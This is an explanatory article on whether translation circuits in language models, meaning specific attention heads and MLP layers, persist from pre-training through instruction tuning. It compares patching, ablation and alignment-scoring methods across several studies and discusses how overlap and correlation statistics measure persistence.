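# Whether translation circuits in language models persist from pre-training through instruction tuning

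## What a translation circuit is and what it would mean for one to persist

A translation circuit consists of the parts of a language model, and the connections between them, that translate text from one language into another. Language models develop the ability to translate without anyone programming it, as they learn to predict the next piece of text in very large collections. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that reverse-engineers the computations of neural networks, have traced much of this ability to a small fraction of a model's parts.

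Most studies of translation circuits have used base models, which have had only pre-training. The chatbots and translation systems in everyday use have had several further rounds of training, each of which changes the weights, the numbers that determine what the model computes. The parts that mattered for translation before those rounds may or may not matter afterwards. Finding out requires experiments and a clear definition of persistence, because "the circuit persists" can mean at least four different things.

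### The transformer as a running sum

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns each token a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this process as a running sum, called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result back in, so at any depth the vector at a position equals the original token vector plus everything that earlier layers have added.

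Attention heads and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers do the adding. An attention head takes information from some token positions and adds it at another. Each layer contains many heads, which add their outputs independently. An MLP layer transforms the information accumulated at each position separately. Meta's LLaMA-2-7B, for instance, has 32 layers with 32 heads each, for a total of 1,024 heads and 32 MLP layers.

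A concrete prompt helps. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models*, gave models short prompts of this form:

> English: "cloud" - 中文: "

中文 means "Chinese", and the correct continuation is 云, the Chinese word for "cloud". The words were chosen to be a single token in both languages, so that one prediction shows whether the translation succeeded.

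The model makes that prediction at the last token, an opening quotation mark. The quotation mark's own vector contains nothing about clouds or Chinese, and MLP layers cannot move information between tokens, so attention heads have to bring that information from earlier in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues sorted the heads that matter in LLaMA-2-7B into three types. Source heads attend mainly to the word being translated, indicator heads attend to "English", "中文" and the colons, and positional heads attend mostly to neighbouring tokens.

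After the last layer, the model multiplies the sum at the final position by an unembedding matrix, which contains one vector for every token in the vocabulary. The result is a score for each possible next token, its logit. Leaving aside a rescaling step that real models apply, the logit of a token $t$ is

$$\text{logit}(t) = u_t \cdot \Big(x_0 + \sum_{h} a_h + \sum_{\ell} m_\ell\Big)$$

Here $x_0$ is the starting vector of the quotation mark, $a_h$ is what head $h$ added at that position, $m_\ell$ is what the MLP in layer $\ell$ added there, and $u_t$ is the unembedding vector of token $t$. If the logit of 云 is the highest, 云 is the model's most probable next token.

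Since the brackets multiply out, every component makes a direct contribution to the logit of 云, but ranking components by that contribution would miss many that act through later layers. A source head in the middle of the network may add a representation of "cloud" that does not point towards 云, and later MLP layers may then turn it into one that does. The head's direct contribution is then close to zero even though the translation fails without it. Measurements by Zhang and colleagues are consistent with this. The similarity between the MLP layers' input and the source word rises steeply between layers 15 and 25 and then falls, while the layers' output moves towards the target word.

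This is why researchers speak of circuits as well as lists of components. They can draw a model as a graph whose nodes are components, with an edge from each component to any later one that takes in its output. Because all outputs go through the same running sum, each component can in principle feed every later one, so the graph has very many edges. The graphs in *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) had 87,000 to 390,000 edges, for models of only three to four billion parameters. A circuit is the small part of the graph that does the task.

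Translation may involve more than one such part. In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) studied whole sentences in base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and split the task into producing the right language and preserving the meaning. In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, only 13 percent of the heads that ranked in the top 5 percent by importance for either job did so for both. On the cloud prompt, a model that failed to produce the right language could answer with the French *nuage*, while one that failed to preserve the meaning could answer with an unrelated Chinese word. Further training could in principle disrupt one of these abilities without affecting the other.

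### What each stage of training trains on

In pre-training, the first stage, the model predicts the next token across raw text that can run to trillions of tokens. Researchers still dispute how the ability to translate arises at this stage. *Finding the Translation Switch* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that early work attributed it to sentences that happened to appear next to their translations in the training text, but later experiments found the ability even after researchers had removed such text.

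Continued pre-training keeps the same objective but changes the data, often to add languages. Zhang and colleagues continued LLaMA-2-7B on one billion tokens of OSCAR, a multilingual collection of web text. For *Tower+*, Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) used 32 billion tokens in 27 languages and dialects. About a third of their data was parallel text, meaning sentences paired with their translations, and they wrote each pair as a translation instruction followed by the answer. So a model may or may not have seen translations during continued pre-training.

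Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on prompts paired with desired answers, which are translations when translation is the only task. Zhang and colleagues used validation data from the 2017 to 2022 rounds of WMT, the annual machine translation competition. The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes fine-tuning Google's released Gemma 3 models on a much larger scale, for 200,000 steps, using human translations and synthetic ones from Gemini.

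Instruction tuning applies the same procedure to varied requests. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) provides a complete open recipe, including the model after each stage. It targets knowledge recall, reasoning, mathematics, coding, instruction following, chat and safety, but does not list translation as a core skill. Rei and colleagues wanted a good translator that could also hold a conversation, and about 22 percent of their 1.3 million examples were translation.

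The next stage is preference tuning, which trains the model on pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. In some of the pairs used in *Tower+*, the better answer was a professional linguist's correction of a machine translation, and the worse one was the original. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, and training reinforces those that score well. The score may depend on whether a mathematical result is correct or on how well a text is translated. Rei and colleagues rewarded their model for following instructions while translating, such as converting every date to another format, and TranslateGemma's developers used automatic measures of translation quality as rewards.

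The amount of data varies widely between stages. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that Tülu 3 was trained on about a million preference pairs, then with reinforcement learning on about 10,000 prompts. It also says that leading models go through many such rounds, sometimes with separately trained models merged at the end, so the sequence above is a simplification. A later stage may also undo some of what an earlier one taught. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which covers 1,600 languages, uses supervised fine-tuning to restore instruction-following that continued pre-training may have damaged.

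For translation circuits, the most important distinction is between SFT on translation pairs and general instruction tuning, which use the same algorithm on different data. When every training example is a translation, every update acts on whatever the model uses to translate, and if the base model already translates tolerably, slightly adjusting existing components may be the easiest way to improve. Instruction tuning may contain hardly any translation. If so, its effects on the circuit would be side effects of learning to write code or answer in a chat format, and there is no obvious reason to expect them to match the effects of translation training in size or location. A finding that translation heads survive training on WMT pairs is therefore weak evidence that they survive instruction tuning.

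### Active components and causally important ones

A component is active during translation if its output is large or distinctive while the model translates. Translation causally depends on the component if changing its output changes the translation. Only an intervention can show causal dependence, by replacing or removing the component's output and measuring the change in the logit of 云.

A component can be active during translation and still have little effect on it. Wu and colleagues studied Gemma-2-2B-IT, an instruction-tuned model from Google, using sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that break a model's internal vectors into thousands of separate features. A feature is a finer unit than a head or an MLP layer, but the same distinction applies. They found 1,004 features that were active on at least 60 percent of their translation prompts. Of these, only 45 pushed the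 model's internal state in a consistent direction across prompts when switched on. Setting highly consistent features in layer 25 to zero raised the rate of unfaithful output, such as text in the wrong language or no translation at all, by 48 percentage points. Removing low-consistency features had a negligible effect, though these had also been active on most of the prompts.

Attention patterns can mislead in the same way. A head that attends strongly to "cloud" may look like part of the translation circuit even if its output has no effect on the model's prediction of 云. The attention can even be a result of the prediction. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) studied heads that attend to the letter of a suggested answer in multiple-choice questions, and they warn that a head may attend to a letter simply because the model is about to choose it. They treat attention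 patterns as descriptive and base their causal claims on interventions.

Causal importance is always relative to a comparison. Zhang and colleagues compared the cloud prompt with one in which "Nothing" replaces 中文. A head that does the same thing on both prompts, such as detecting that a quotation has just opened, will not show up, even if the model could not produce a sensible next token without it. "Important for translation" thus means important for whatever differs between the translation prompt and its counterpart, so two studies with different counterparts can reach different conclusions about the same model without either being wrong.

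### Four meanings of persistence

Suppose that in a base model head A brings information about "cloud" to the final position, head B does the same for 中文, and an MLP layer M combines the two into a push towards 云. Somebody then fine-tunes the model, and it still answers 云. One can now ask:

1. Are the same components important? They are if replacing the outputs of A, B and M still lowers the logit of 云. They are not if the work has moved to other heads.
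2. Do they play the same role? A may remain important but now attend to 中文, with some other head supplying "cloud".
3. Is their effect equally strong? Replacing A's output may have cut the logit by 10 percent before tuning and cut it by 3 percent now.
4. Are they connected in the same way? A may have worked through M before and may now work through a different MLP layer.

A circuit persists in the basic sense if the answer to the first question is yes. The correct translation, 云, is not enough to answer any of the four questions, because a model can keep translating well with different parts.

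Work on other tasks indicates that a circuit's heads can persist more fully than its connections. Pandere and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of three models on prompts that state a falsehood, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball. The most important heads largely coincided, and only two or three per model changed role. The connections matched less well than the heads in all three models, most clearly in Qwen. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that base and tuned models share many but not all of their top-ranked connections.

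A circuit's strength before and after tuning should be compared relative to how often each model shows the behaviour. In Gemma, the base model followed the false statement on 87 percent of prompts and the tuned model on 37 percent. Suppressing five of these heads lowered those rates by 83 and 34 percentage points, respectively. The drop was less than half as large in the tuned model, but suppression removed nearly all of the behaviour in both models, so relative to their starting rates, the heads matter about as much after tuning as before.

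A change in strength can also come from outside the heads. When Gupta and colleagues copied parts of the base model's weights for the heads they studied into a tuned model, its tendency to follow misleading hints barely changed. Swapping attention patterns between the models from the last two stages of training, in six layers just below some of those heads, moved the effect of a suggested answer most of the way from one stage's level to the other's. In the example, A could keep the same weights and still contribute more to 云 because its input from earlier layers has changed.

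All four answers also depend on the size of the unit. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) compares individual neurons in base and tuned versions of two small models. For tasks such as naming capitals, only 8 to 29 percent of the neurons in the tuned model's circuit had been in the base model's, although the circuits remained concentrated in the same layers. An MLP layer such as M can therefore count as persistent even if many of its neurons in the tuned model's circuit were not in the base model's.

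### What depends on the answer

Whether circuits persist matters in practice because people want to apply what they find in base models to tuned ones. Pandere and colleagues argue that because the heads persist, methods for steering or pruning a base model should also work on its instruction-tuned version, and researchers can study the base model and still describe the deployed one. They infer this from the overlap in three small models and did not test whether any such method transfers.

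Some methods need more persistence than others. Lasnier and colleagues record the average output of translation heads on example translations and add it back into the residual stream. Using about one percent of the heads for each of the two jobs, this makes a base model translate without an instruction about as well as it does with one. To reuse those vectors in a tuned model, the same heads would still have to matter, and later components would have to respond to the vectors in much the same way. This is a stronger requirement than overlap between the two models' lists of heads.

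Zhang and colleagues identified the 64 most important heads in the base LLaMA-2-7B model and fine-tuned only those. The model then scored 21.3 on Chinese-to-English translation in BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a reference translation, compared with 20.4 when the whole model was fine-tuned and 15.6 before fine-tuning. This result does not require the heads to persist, because they were identified in the same model that was then fine-tuned. Applying the same list to an instruction-tuned LLaMA would require assuming that the heads had persisted through instruction tuning.

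## How translation components are found in pre-trained models

To choose the 64 heads they fine-tuned, Zhang and colleagues swapped the output of one head at a time and recorded how much the correct translation's score changed. Other researchers have looked for translation heads using methods such as working with whole sentences or checking which source word a head attends to. These methods define importance differently, so they can identify different heads in the same model.

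### Path patching on single words

Zhang and colleagues worked with 139 Chinese, 120 German, 115 Russian and 118 French words, and kept only the prompts that the model answered correctly. They paired each prompt with a counterfactual version that does not ask for a translation. Besides the "Nothing" version, they wrote versions that replace "translate" with "eat", ask for the "flavor" of a word, or request a translation "into a silent rock". Each counterfactual had to be about as fluent as the original, and human annotators had to agree that it no longer asked for a translation.

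For one head and the cloud prompt, the procedure is:

1. Run the model on the cloud prompt and store the output of every component.
2. Run it on the "Nothing" prompt and store those outputs too.
3. Run the cloud prompt again, but replace the chosen head's output with the one from the "Nothing" run. Hold all other heads at their stored outputs from the cloud prompt, and let the MLP layers respond to the change.
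4. Compare the logit of 云 with its value in the first run.

The head's importance is the relative change in the logit of the correct word, averaged over all $N$ prompts:

$$\delta_h = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\tilde{y}_i - y_i}{y_i}$$

Here $y_i$ is the logit on prompt $i$ before the swap and $\tilde{y}_i$ is the logit after it. If the swap lowers the logit of 云 from 20 to 19.7, the change is −1.5 percent. Zhang and colleagues call a head crucial if the change exceeds 1 percent in either direction, so their list can include heads that work against the correct translation.

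Path patching differs from ordinary activation patching in that step 3 holds the other heads fixed, whereas in activation patching every later component responds to the swap. This isolates the effect that travels from the chosen head to the prediction without passing through another head. A head therefore scores zero if it matters only because a later head uses its output. Since only attention heads move information between tokens, the score reflects only what the chosen head adds at the final position. Suppose a head in layer 5 adds something to the vector of "cloud", and a head in layer 15 carries it to the final position. The layer-5 head would look unimportant even if the translation failed without it.

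The 1 percent threshold also has a weakness, because logits have no natural zero. Adding 20 to the logit of every token would leave the model's probabilities unchanged, but the 1.5 percent drop from 20 to 19.7 would become a 0.75 percent drop from 40 to 39.7, and the head would no longer count as crucial. This matters little for ranking heads within one model, but more when the same threshold is applied to two models whose logits differ in overall level.

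In LLaMA-2-7B, fewer than 5 percent of the 1,024 heads (at most 51) passed the threshold. Most were in layers 12 to 20 or in the last two of the model's 32 layers, which are numbered from 0. LLaMA-2-13B and Mistral-7B also had only a few important heads, concentrated in the middle layers. No heads in the early layers directly influenced the prediction, but translation may still depend on them, because the direct effect measured by path patching excludes any influence through later layers.

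The MLP layers followed a similar pattern. Those in layers 0 to 14 had almost no effect, most of the important ones after layer 15 changed the logit by more than 5 percent, and the last one changed it by 70 percent. The last layer's large effect is less surprising given that it adds its output directly to the sum from which the model computes its logits, and no later layer can compensate for a change to that output.

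Zhang and colleagues also found that the crucial heads were similar across languages. They overlapped by more than 60 percent between language pairs with the same source or target, and by more than 70 percent between the two directions of one pair, such as Chinese to English and English to Chinese. If these percentages are the share of one list that also appears in another of equal length, 60 and 70 percent correspond to Jaccard overlaps of about 0.43 and 0.54. Most of the heads therefore do something translation generally requires, but a sizeable minority depend on the languages involved.

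### Head roles and the knockout test

After the patching, Zhang and colleagues divided the crucial heads into source, indicator and positional heads by measuring how much each earlier token contributed to a head's output at the final position. They used attention values, which combine the attention weights with the content the head reads, because a token can have a high attention weight and still contribute almost nothing to the output. They averaged these values over 100 random prompts in each direction between Chinese and English.

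The averages fit the labels of the source and indicator heads, but the positional heads are harder to characterize. Zhang and colleagues define them as attending mostly to adjacent tokens, but describe their measured attention as spread evenly over the prompt. They also say these heads handle grammatical agreement, which single-word prompts can hardly test.

The presence of source heads on the list is somewhat surprising. Both the cloud prompt and its "Nothing" version contain the word "cloud", so a head that delivered the same information about it in both would score zero. A source head that passes the threshold must behave differently when the target language is removed, perhaps by attending to "cloud" only in translation prompts. A more direct test would be to replace "cloud" with "flower" and see whether the head's new output pushes the prediction towards 花, the Chinese word for "flower".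 The labels are based on attention instead, so they are better evidence of where a head gets its input than of what it contributes to the answer.

Path patching also leaves open whether the model would actually get the translation wrong, since a 2 percent drop in the logit of 云 may still leave it the most probable token. To find out, Zhang and colleagues knocked out heads cumulatively, starting with the most important, and measured accuracy on English-to-Chinese words. They used mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average over the counterfactual prompts:

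$$a_h \leftarrow \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_h(\text{counterfactual}_i)$$

Replacing the head's output with its average keeps whatever the head does on every prompt of this form and removes what is specific to translating. Setting the output to zero would remove both, and might break the model just because later layers had never received such an input.

Accuracy fell sharply as the researchers knocked out the crucial heads, but stayed within 2 percent when they knocked out random heads. This confirms that the crucial heads jointly matter for producing the right word. However, the check is not fully independent, because the knockout used the same word set and the same kind of counterfactual as the patching. The random heads are also an easy comparison, since many would have come from early layers, where path patching finds almost nothing. Choosing random heads from layers 12 to 20 would have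 made the test harder.

### Patching only part of a head's output

These results come from the February 2025 preprint, which replaced each head's entire output. The version published at NeurIPS, *Exploring the Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025), introduced a finer method called subspace-intervened path patching. The cloud example shows the motivation for it. "Nothing" differs from 中文 in more than one way, since it is an English word written in Latin letters. Replacing a head's entire output brings in all of these differences, including any unrelated to translation.

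A subspace intervention changes the output only along selected directions. If $a_h$ is the head's output on the original prompt, $a'_h$ its output on the counterfactual, and $P$ a projection onto those directions, the general form is

$$\tilde{a}_h = a_h + P(a'_h - a_h)$$

If the directions span the whole space, $P$ changes nothing and this is ordinary patching. If they span only the part of the output that encodes, for example, the requested language, the patch leaves the head's other information unchanged.

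This precision depends on choosing the right directions, and a subspace patch can also change a prediction by activating a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. With the finer method, Zhang and colleagues again report a sparse set of components, with heads that extract the source word, the translation indicators and positional information. They add that the components generalise to translating whole sentences.

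### Activation patching on whole sentences

Translating a sentence takes many predictions, compared with only one for a single word, and some of them reveal little about translation. For example, once a French translation has begun "Peu après le début des", the model can continue in French without an instruction or an example. A patching experiment at that point could miss the heads that determine the output language.

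Lasnier and colleagues dealt with this by comparing a clean prompt with a corrupted one at every position in the sentence. The clean prompt contains five sentences with their translations, followed by a sixth sentence to translate. It doesn't mention translation or name a language, so the model has to infer the task from the examples. The sentences came from FLORES-200, a collection of the same texts in about 200 languages.

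They corrupted the examples in two ways. One version translates each example sentence correctly but into the wrong language, such as Japanese or Hindi instead of French. These examples still show that the task is translation, but not which language to translate into. The other version follows each example sentence with an unrelated French sentence, which shows the output language but not that the output should mean the same as the source.

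The researchers then fed the model the correct translation one token at a time, under both the clean prompt $c$ and a corrupted prompt $\tilde{c}$. At each position $i$ they compared the two sets of probabilities for the next token using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. They patched at the position where it was largest:

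$$i^* = \arg\max_i \; D_{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid c, y_{<i}) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid \tilde{c}, y_{<i})\big)$$

Here $y_{<i}$ is the part of the correct translation that precedes position $i$. The patch takes the head's average output over many clean prompts, $\bar{a}_h$, and inserts it into a run on the corrupted prompt. The score is the resulting change in the log-probability of the correct token:

$$\Delta_h = \log p(y_{i^*} \mid \tilde{c}, y_{<i^*}, a_h \leftarrow \bar{a}_h) - \log p(y_{i^*} \mid \tilde{c}, y_{<i^*})$$

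If inserting the average raises the probability of the right French word from 10 to 20 percent, the head scores $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. Lasnier and colleagues use "language heads" for heads that score high under the mixed-language corruption, and "translation heads" for those that score high under the unrelated-sentence corruption.

This method patches clean outputs into a corrupted run, whereas Zhang and colleagues patch corrupted outputs into a clean run. The direction matters when heads depend on each other. Suppose either of two heads can supply the target language on its own. Corrupting one in a clean run changes little because the other still works, but restoring one in a corrupted run repairs the prediction. If the model needs both heads, corrupting either one damages the prediction, but restoring only one has no effect. So corrupting heads tends to miss backups, while restoring them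 tends to miss heads that work only in combination.

Lasnier and colleagues applied the method to 20 translation directions, all into or out of English, in base models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, only five to ten heads stood out, and they were largely the same in every direction. The top 5 percent of its language heads and the top 5 percent of its translation heads had a Jaccard overlap of 0.13, which means that about 23 percent of each list also appears on the other. Two random lists of that length would have an overlap of about 0.03, so the two groups share more heads than expected by chance, though most of the listed heads belong to only one group. The overlap was typically below 0.2 in the other Gemma, Qwen and Llama models.

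The choice of position mattered little. In the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, patching at the first token of the translation found the same top two language heads as the KL method. The number of examples hardly mattered either, as long as there was at least one. With none, no head had much effect, because nothing in the clean prompt indicated the task.

Heads were also hard to find when a model was bad at the language. Qwen3 struggles to produce Swahili, and almost no head stood out for English to Swahili. Language heads had smaller effects for translation into English, which the researchers attribute to the large amount of English in Gemma's training data. A low score can therefore mean that the model can't do the task, or that it would have produced the right language anyway.

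### Testing the heads by steering and removal

Heads that score highly at one position may not matter for a complete translation. Lasnier and colleagues tested this in two ways, on sentences they had not used to find the heads. In one test, they steered the model by adding the heads' average outputs at every generated token. The prompt was now a sentence in question-and-answer format, with no examples or instruction.

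With 1 percent of the heads from each group, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 averaged 34.9 BLEU from English into the ten other languages, compared with 37.5 when it was given five examples in the prompt. The average outputs of at most a few dozen heads thus contain nearly everything the model gets from the examples.

Steering with only one group gave much worse results overall. In the published English-to-French examples, the two groups' effects are less distinct than their labels suggest. With translation heads alone, the model conveyed the meaning of all five sentences but wrote two of the translations in Chinese and one in Spanish. With language heads alone, it always wrote in French, answering only "Vrai" ("true") twice but translating the other three sentences properly. Either the language heads also contribute something to translating, or the model sometimes infers the task from the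 output language.

Other measurements support the distinction more clearly. Translation-head vectors from one language pair worked for another with little loss, except in pairs involving Wolof, a West African language that the model handles poorly. The researchers also converted the vectors into the closest vocabulary tokens. In the 4-billion-parameter Gemma, the top language head gave "French", "Québec" and "France" for translation into French, and "Tanzania" and "Kenya" for Swahili. The top translation head gave a mix of tokens from many scripts, and much the same tokens recurred across language pairs. This indicates that the language vectors identify the target language, while the translation vectors are largely independent of it.

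In the other test, the researchers set the heads' outputs to zero and gave the model an ordinary instruction naming both languages. Removing 1 percent of the heads damaged translation substantially, and more than removing random heads did. When Gemma translated out of English, removing the language heads made translation collapse, with the model switching between several languages within a sentence, while removing the translation heads made it decline more gradually. When Gemma translated into English, removing the translation heads caused most of the damage, and the output stayed in English whichever group was removed.

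These heads were identified using prompts with examples, but removing them also broke translation on prompts with an instruction, so they are not specific to one prompt format. This helps when comparing a base model, which usually needs examples, with a tuned model, which is trained to follow instructions.

### Scoring attention against word alignments

Both patching methods start from a change in the prediction and work back to the heads. In *Token Alignment Heads*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) instead start from what a head does, and look for heads that link each word of a translation to the source word it translates. This idea goes back to word alignment in older statistical translation systems.

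The abstract gives the findings without figures. A machine-written summary of *Token Alignment Heads* on the website Paper Notes describes the scoring in more detail, and the formula and numbers in this and the next two paragraphs come from that second-hand account, so they are less secure than the others here. According to the summary, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o mark which source token each translated token corresponds to, and kept the pairs it was at least 90 percent confident about. They then let the model translate and counted how often a head's strongest attention fell on the right source token:

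$$TS_h = \frac{g_h}{m}$$

Here $m$ is the number of translated tokens that have a counterpart in the source, and $g_h$ is the number for which head $h$ attends most strongly to that counterpart. Suppose a model translates "The cloud is white" as "Le nuage est blanc", with one token per word. A head that attends most strongly to "cloud" as the model produces "nuage", but to the wrong word for the other three, scores 0.25. A head counts as a token alignment head if its average score over many sentences is above 0.1, a low threshold that lets it miss the right word almost nine times out of ten.

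By this definition, fewer than 8 percent of heads qualify in any of the models, mostly in the middle layers. According to the summary, Llama-3.1-8B repeated the English sentence word for word when its top 30 alignment heads were masked. It could still read the source and write fluently, but it could no longer translate.

A high score shows only where a head attends, so Liu and colleagues also removed the high-scoring heads. Translation got much worse, while removing random other heads had little effect. Removing the high-scoring heads harmed translation disproportionately and had varied effects on other multilingual tasks. This is good evidence that the group as a whole is causally important, but weaker evidence about any particular head, because some heads in a group can merely follow the alignment while others contribute to the translation.

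The method doesn't require a counterfactual prompt, but it detects fewer kinds of components than patching does. An indicator head that attends to 中文 will never score well, because the name of the target language isn't the source of any word in the translation. Language heads won't score well either, unless they also follow the alignment. Liu and colleagues report that the alignment heads are present in every model they studied and are largely the same across language pairs. They also tracked how the heads form during pre-training.

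### Whether the methods select the same heads

Lasnier and colleagues checked their heads against those from earlier work. For LLaMA-2-7B and English to Chinese, they could compare their results directly with the ranking of Zhang and colleagues:

| Head in LLaMA-2-7B | Rank by path patching on words (Zhang and colleagues) | Result of activation patching on sentences (Lasnier and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
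| Layer 31, head 8 | 1 | Effect close to zero |
| Layer 30, head 18 | In the top 5 | Language head |
| Layer 14, head 10 | In the top 5 | Language head |
| Layer 12, head 17 | In the top 5 | Language head |
| Layer 16, head 26 | In the top 5 | Language head |
| Layer 15, head 9 | 8 | Third-ranked translation head |

Four of the top five heads found with single words were also found with whole sentences, using a different corruption, a different score and patching in the opposite direction. If the language heads are the top 5 percent, a randomly chosen head would have about a one in twenty chance of being among them. This overlap is strong evidence that these heads matter for translation and are not products of one experimental design.

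Nearly all of the agreement is on language heads, though, probably because of how the prompts were corrupted. Replacing 中文 with "Nothing" removes the target language but keeps the source word, which is much closer to the corruption Lasnier and colleagues used to find language heads than to the one they used to find translation heads. Path patching with these prompts should therefore find mostly heads that respond to the requested language.

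The disagreement about head 8 in layer 31 is more striking because path patching ranks that head first. Neither study tested an explanation, but averaging may be the reason. Lasnier and colleagues insert a head's average output over many sentences, which preserves what the head contributes every time and cancels what it contributes only for a particular sentence. If a head in the last layer directly made 云 more likely on the cloud prompt and 花 more likely on the flower prompt, its average would favour neither. Path patching would still detect the head, provided its output changed when 中文 became "Nothing". Alternatively, the head may matter for single words but have little to do with sentences.

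Averaging could also explain why Lasnier and colleagues' results differ from those of Liu and colleagues. Lasnier and colleagues did not find the token alignment heads of the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen base model among their translation heads, and they attribute this to the different aims of the two methods. An alignment head selects a different source word at each step, and averaging over sentences removes that variation. If so, both methods could be right about the same model. The translation heads would signal that the answer should mean the same as the source, and the alignment heads would retrieve the words.

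Other work gives the translation heads some support. In 2024, Wang and colleagues patched LLaMA-2-7B to reduce repetition and wrong-language output, and reported 12 heads that mattered across several languages. Three of their top five are also among the top five translation heads that Lasnier and colleagues found for English to Chinese. None of these three is among the six heads in the table, so two patching studies of the same model can each match a third and still rank different heads highest.

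In a model whose weights never changed, switching methods left the top-ranked head with almost no effect, and switching only the language pair replaced up to 40 percent of the crucial heads. A difference that large between a base model and its tuned version is therefore evidence about training only if the researchers used the same method, prompts and languages for both. Even then, the tuned model may respond differently to the prompt itself. For instance, it may treat "English: "cloud" - Nothing:" as a question to be answered in conversation. Its heads would then score differently even if what they do in translation hadn't changed.

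## How persistence is tested

Researchers who run the same method on a base model and its tuned version get two sets of importance scores, and have to decide whether the scores are similar enough to say the circuit persisted. Tests range from comparing two plots by eye to moving activations from one model into the other. They differ in strength and in whether they address the components' importance, roles, effect sizes or connections.

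### Comparing maps and lists

The weakest test is to compare importance maps by eye. An importance map is a grid with one square per head, coloured by how much patching the head changes the logit of the correct word. Zhang and colleagues compared such maps of LLaMA-2-7B before and after further training, but did not compute an overlap. The maps can reveal a large shift, such as important heads appearing in new layers. Small changes are much harder to judge, because the eye goes to the darkest squares and their darkness depends on the colour scale. A visual comparison also gives no number to compare with chance.

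The next test takes the highest-ranked heads from each model and counts how many the two lists share. Suppose each list contains 50 of LLaMA-2-7B's 1,024 heads, and 40 heads appear on both. The Jaccard overlap is

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} = \frac{40}{50 + 50 - 40} \approx 0.67$$

Two lists of 50 heads drawn at random from the model's 1,024 would share about 50 × 50 / 1,024 ≈ 2.4 heads, an overlap of about 0.025. An overlap of 0.67 is far above that, but a stricter baseline draws the random lists only from the 352 heads in layers 12 to 20 and the last two layers, where most crucial heads are. Those lists would share about seven heads, an overlap of 0.08. This is still low, but it is three times the first baseline, and the difference matters more when the observed overlap is modest.

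Jaccard overlap also falls when the lists differ in length. If all 50 of the base model's heads are on a list of 100 for the tuned model, the overlap is only 0.5, even though every original head is still important. It helps to also report the share of the base model's heads that appear on the tuned model's list, which here is 100 percent. Neither number measures what the heads do or how they are connected.

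### How much a model differs from itself

Even if training changed nothing, the two lists would probably not match exactly, because each is an estimate from a limited set of prompts. Researchers therefore need a second baseline, the overlap between repeated runs on one model with different prompts or samples.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured how much circuits change when the prompts used to find them change. They tested GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version on three English tasks, such as making a verb agree with its noun, and compared the circuits' edges. In one experiment they bootstrapped the original prompts, drawing 100 datasets with replacement so that each repeated some prompts and left out others. Averaged over models and tasks, the resulting circuits had a Jaccard overlap of only 0.56. The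 overlap was 0.79 with newly generated prompts and 0.80 with paraphrased ones.

In the example above, two lists of 50 heads would share about 36 heads at an overlap of 0.56 and about 44 at 0.80. The 40 shared heads, an overlap of 0.67, fall between the two. That overlap would give no sign that training had changed anything if the baseline were 0.56, but it might reflect a small real change if the baseline were 0.80. Both baseline figures come from edges rather than heads, and from tasks other than translation, so they can't serve directly as the baseline for a translation study, but they show that 0.67 is hard to interpret without one.

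Some of the variation comes from the prompts. When Méloux and colleagues measured the effect of each edge in GPT-2 small exactly, it typically varied from prompt to prompt by about half its average size. Where a cut-off decides which components belong to a circuit, small fluctuations can change which ones are included. If heads varied as much as edges, a head with a true average effect of 1.05 percent would fall below a 1 percent threshold in about one in eight runs on 139 words.

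Changing the method can matter more than changing the prompts. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, one combination of settings produced a circuit that had an overlap of 0.09 with the typical circuit for the same task. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) also varied analytic choices, including the metric, the prompts and the kind of ablation. Its instability score, based on Jaccard overlap, was 0.27 for discovered circuits and 0.42 for random circuits of the same size. The discovered circuits therefore carry information, but part of what they show depends on the analyst's choices.

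Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if its overlap across bootstrap samples is at least 0.8. They also found that circuits in the instruction-tuned Llama were about as unstable as those in its base version. This suggests that tuning does not by itself make the measurements much noisier, which would help studies that compare circuits before and after tuning, but one pair of small models is thin evidence.

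### Correlating all the scores

A correlation over all heads avoids the need to decide where a list should end. Spearman's rank correlation compares the position of each head in the two rankings:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_h d_h^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of heads and $d_h$ is the difference between head $h$'s two ranks. The result is 1 if the rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

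Rank correlation can understate persistence because most heads have almost no effect on translation, so their order is mostly noise. Suppose a model has 1,024 heads, and tuning preserves the ranks of the top 50 but shuffles the rest at random. The rank correlation is then only about 0.14, even though the important heads have all persisted. Pearson's correlation, which uses the scores instead of the ranks, has the opposite weakness, since a few heads with very large effects can dominate it. Neither measure detects a uniform change in strength, so both would still be 1 if tuning halved every head's effect.

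A high correlation may also reflect heads that are useful for almost any task. Zhang, Yu and colleagues checked for this in *The Same but Different* (2025), which compared English and Chinese in BLOOM-560M, a multilingual model. The model had to complete sentences such as "Susan and Mary went to the bar. Susan gave a drink to" with the right name. They recorded how often each head contributed strongly and found a Pearson correlation of 0.72 between the two languages. The correlation between the English version and an unrelated task about the past tense was still 0.48.

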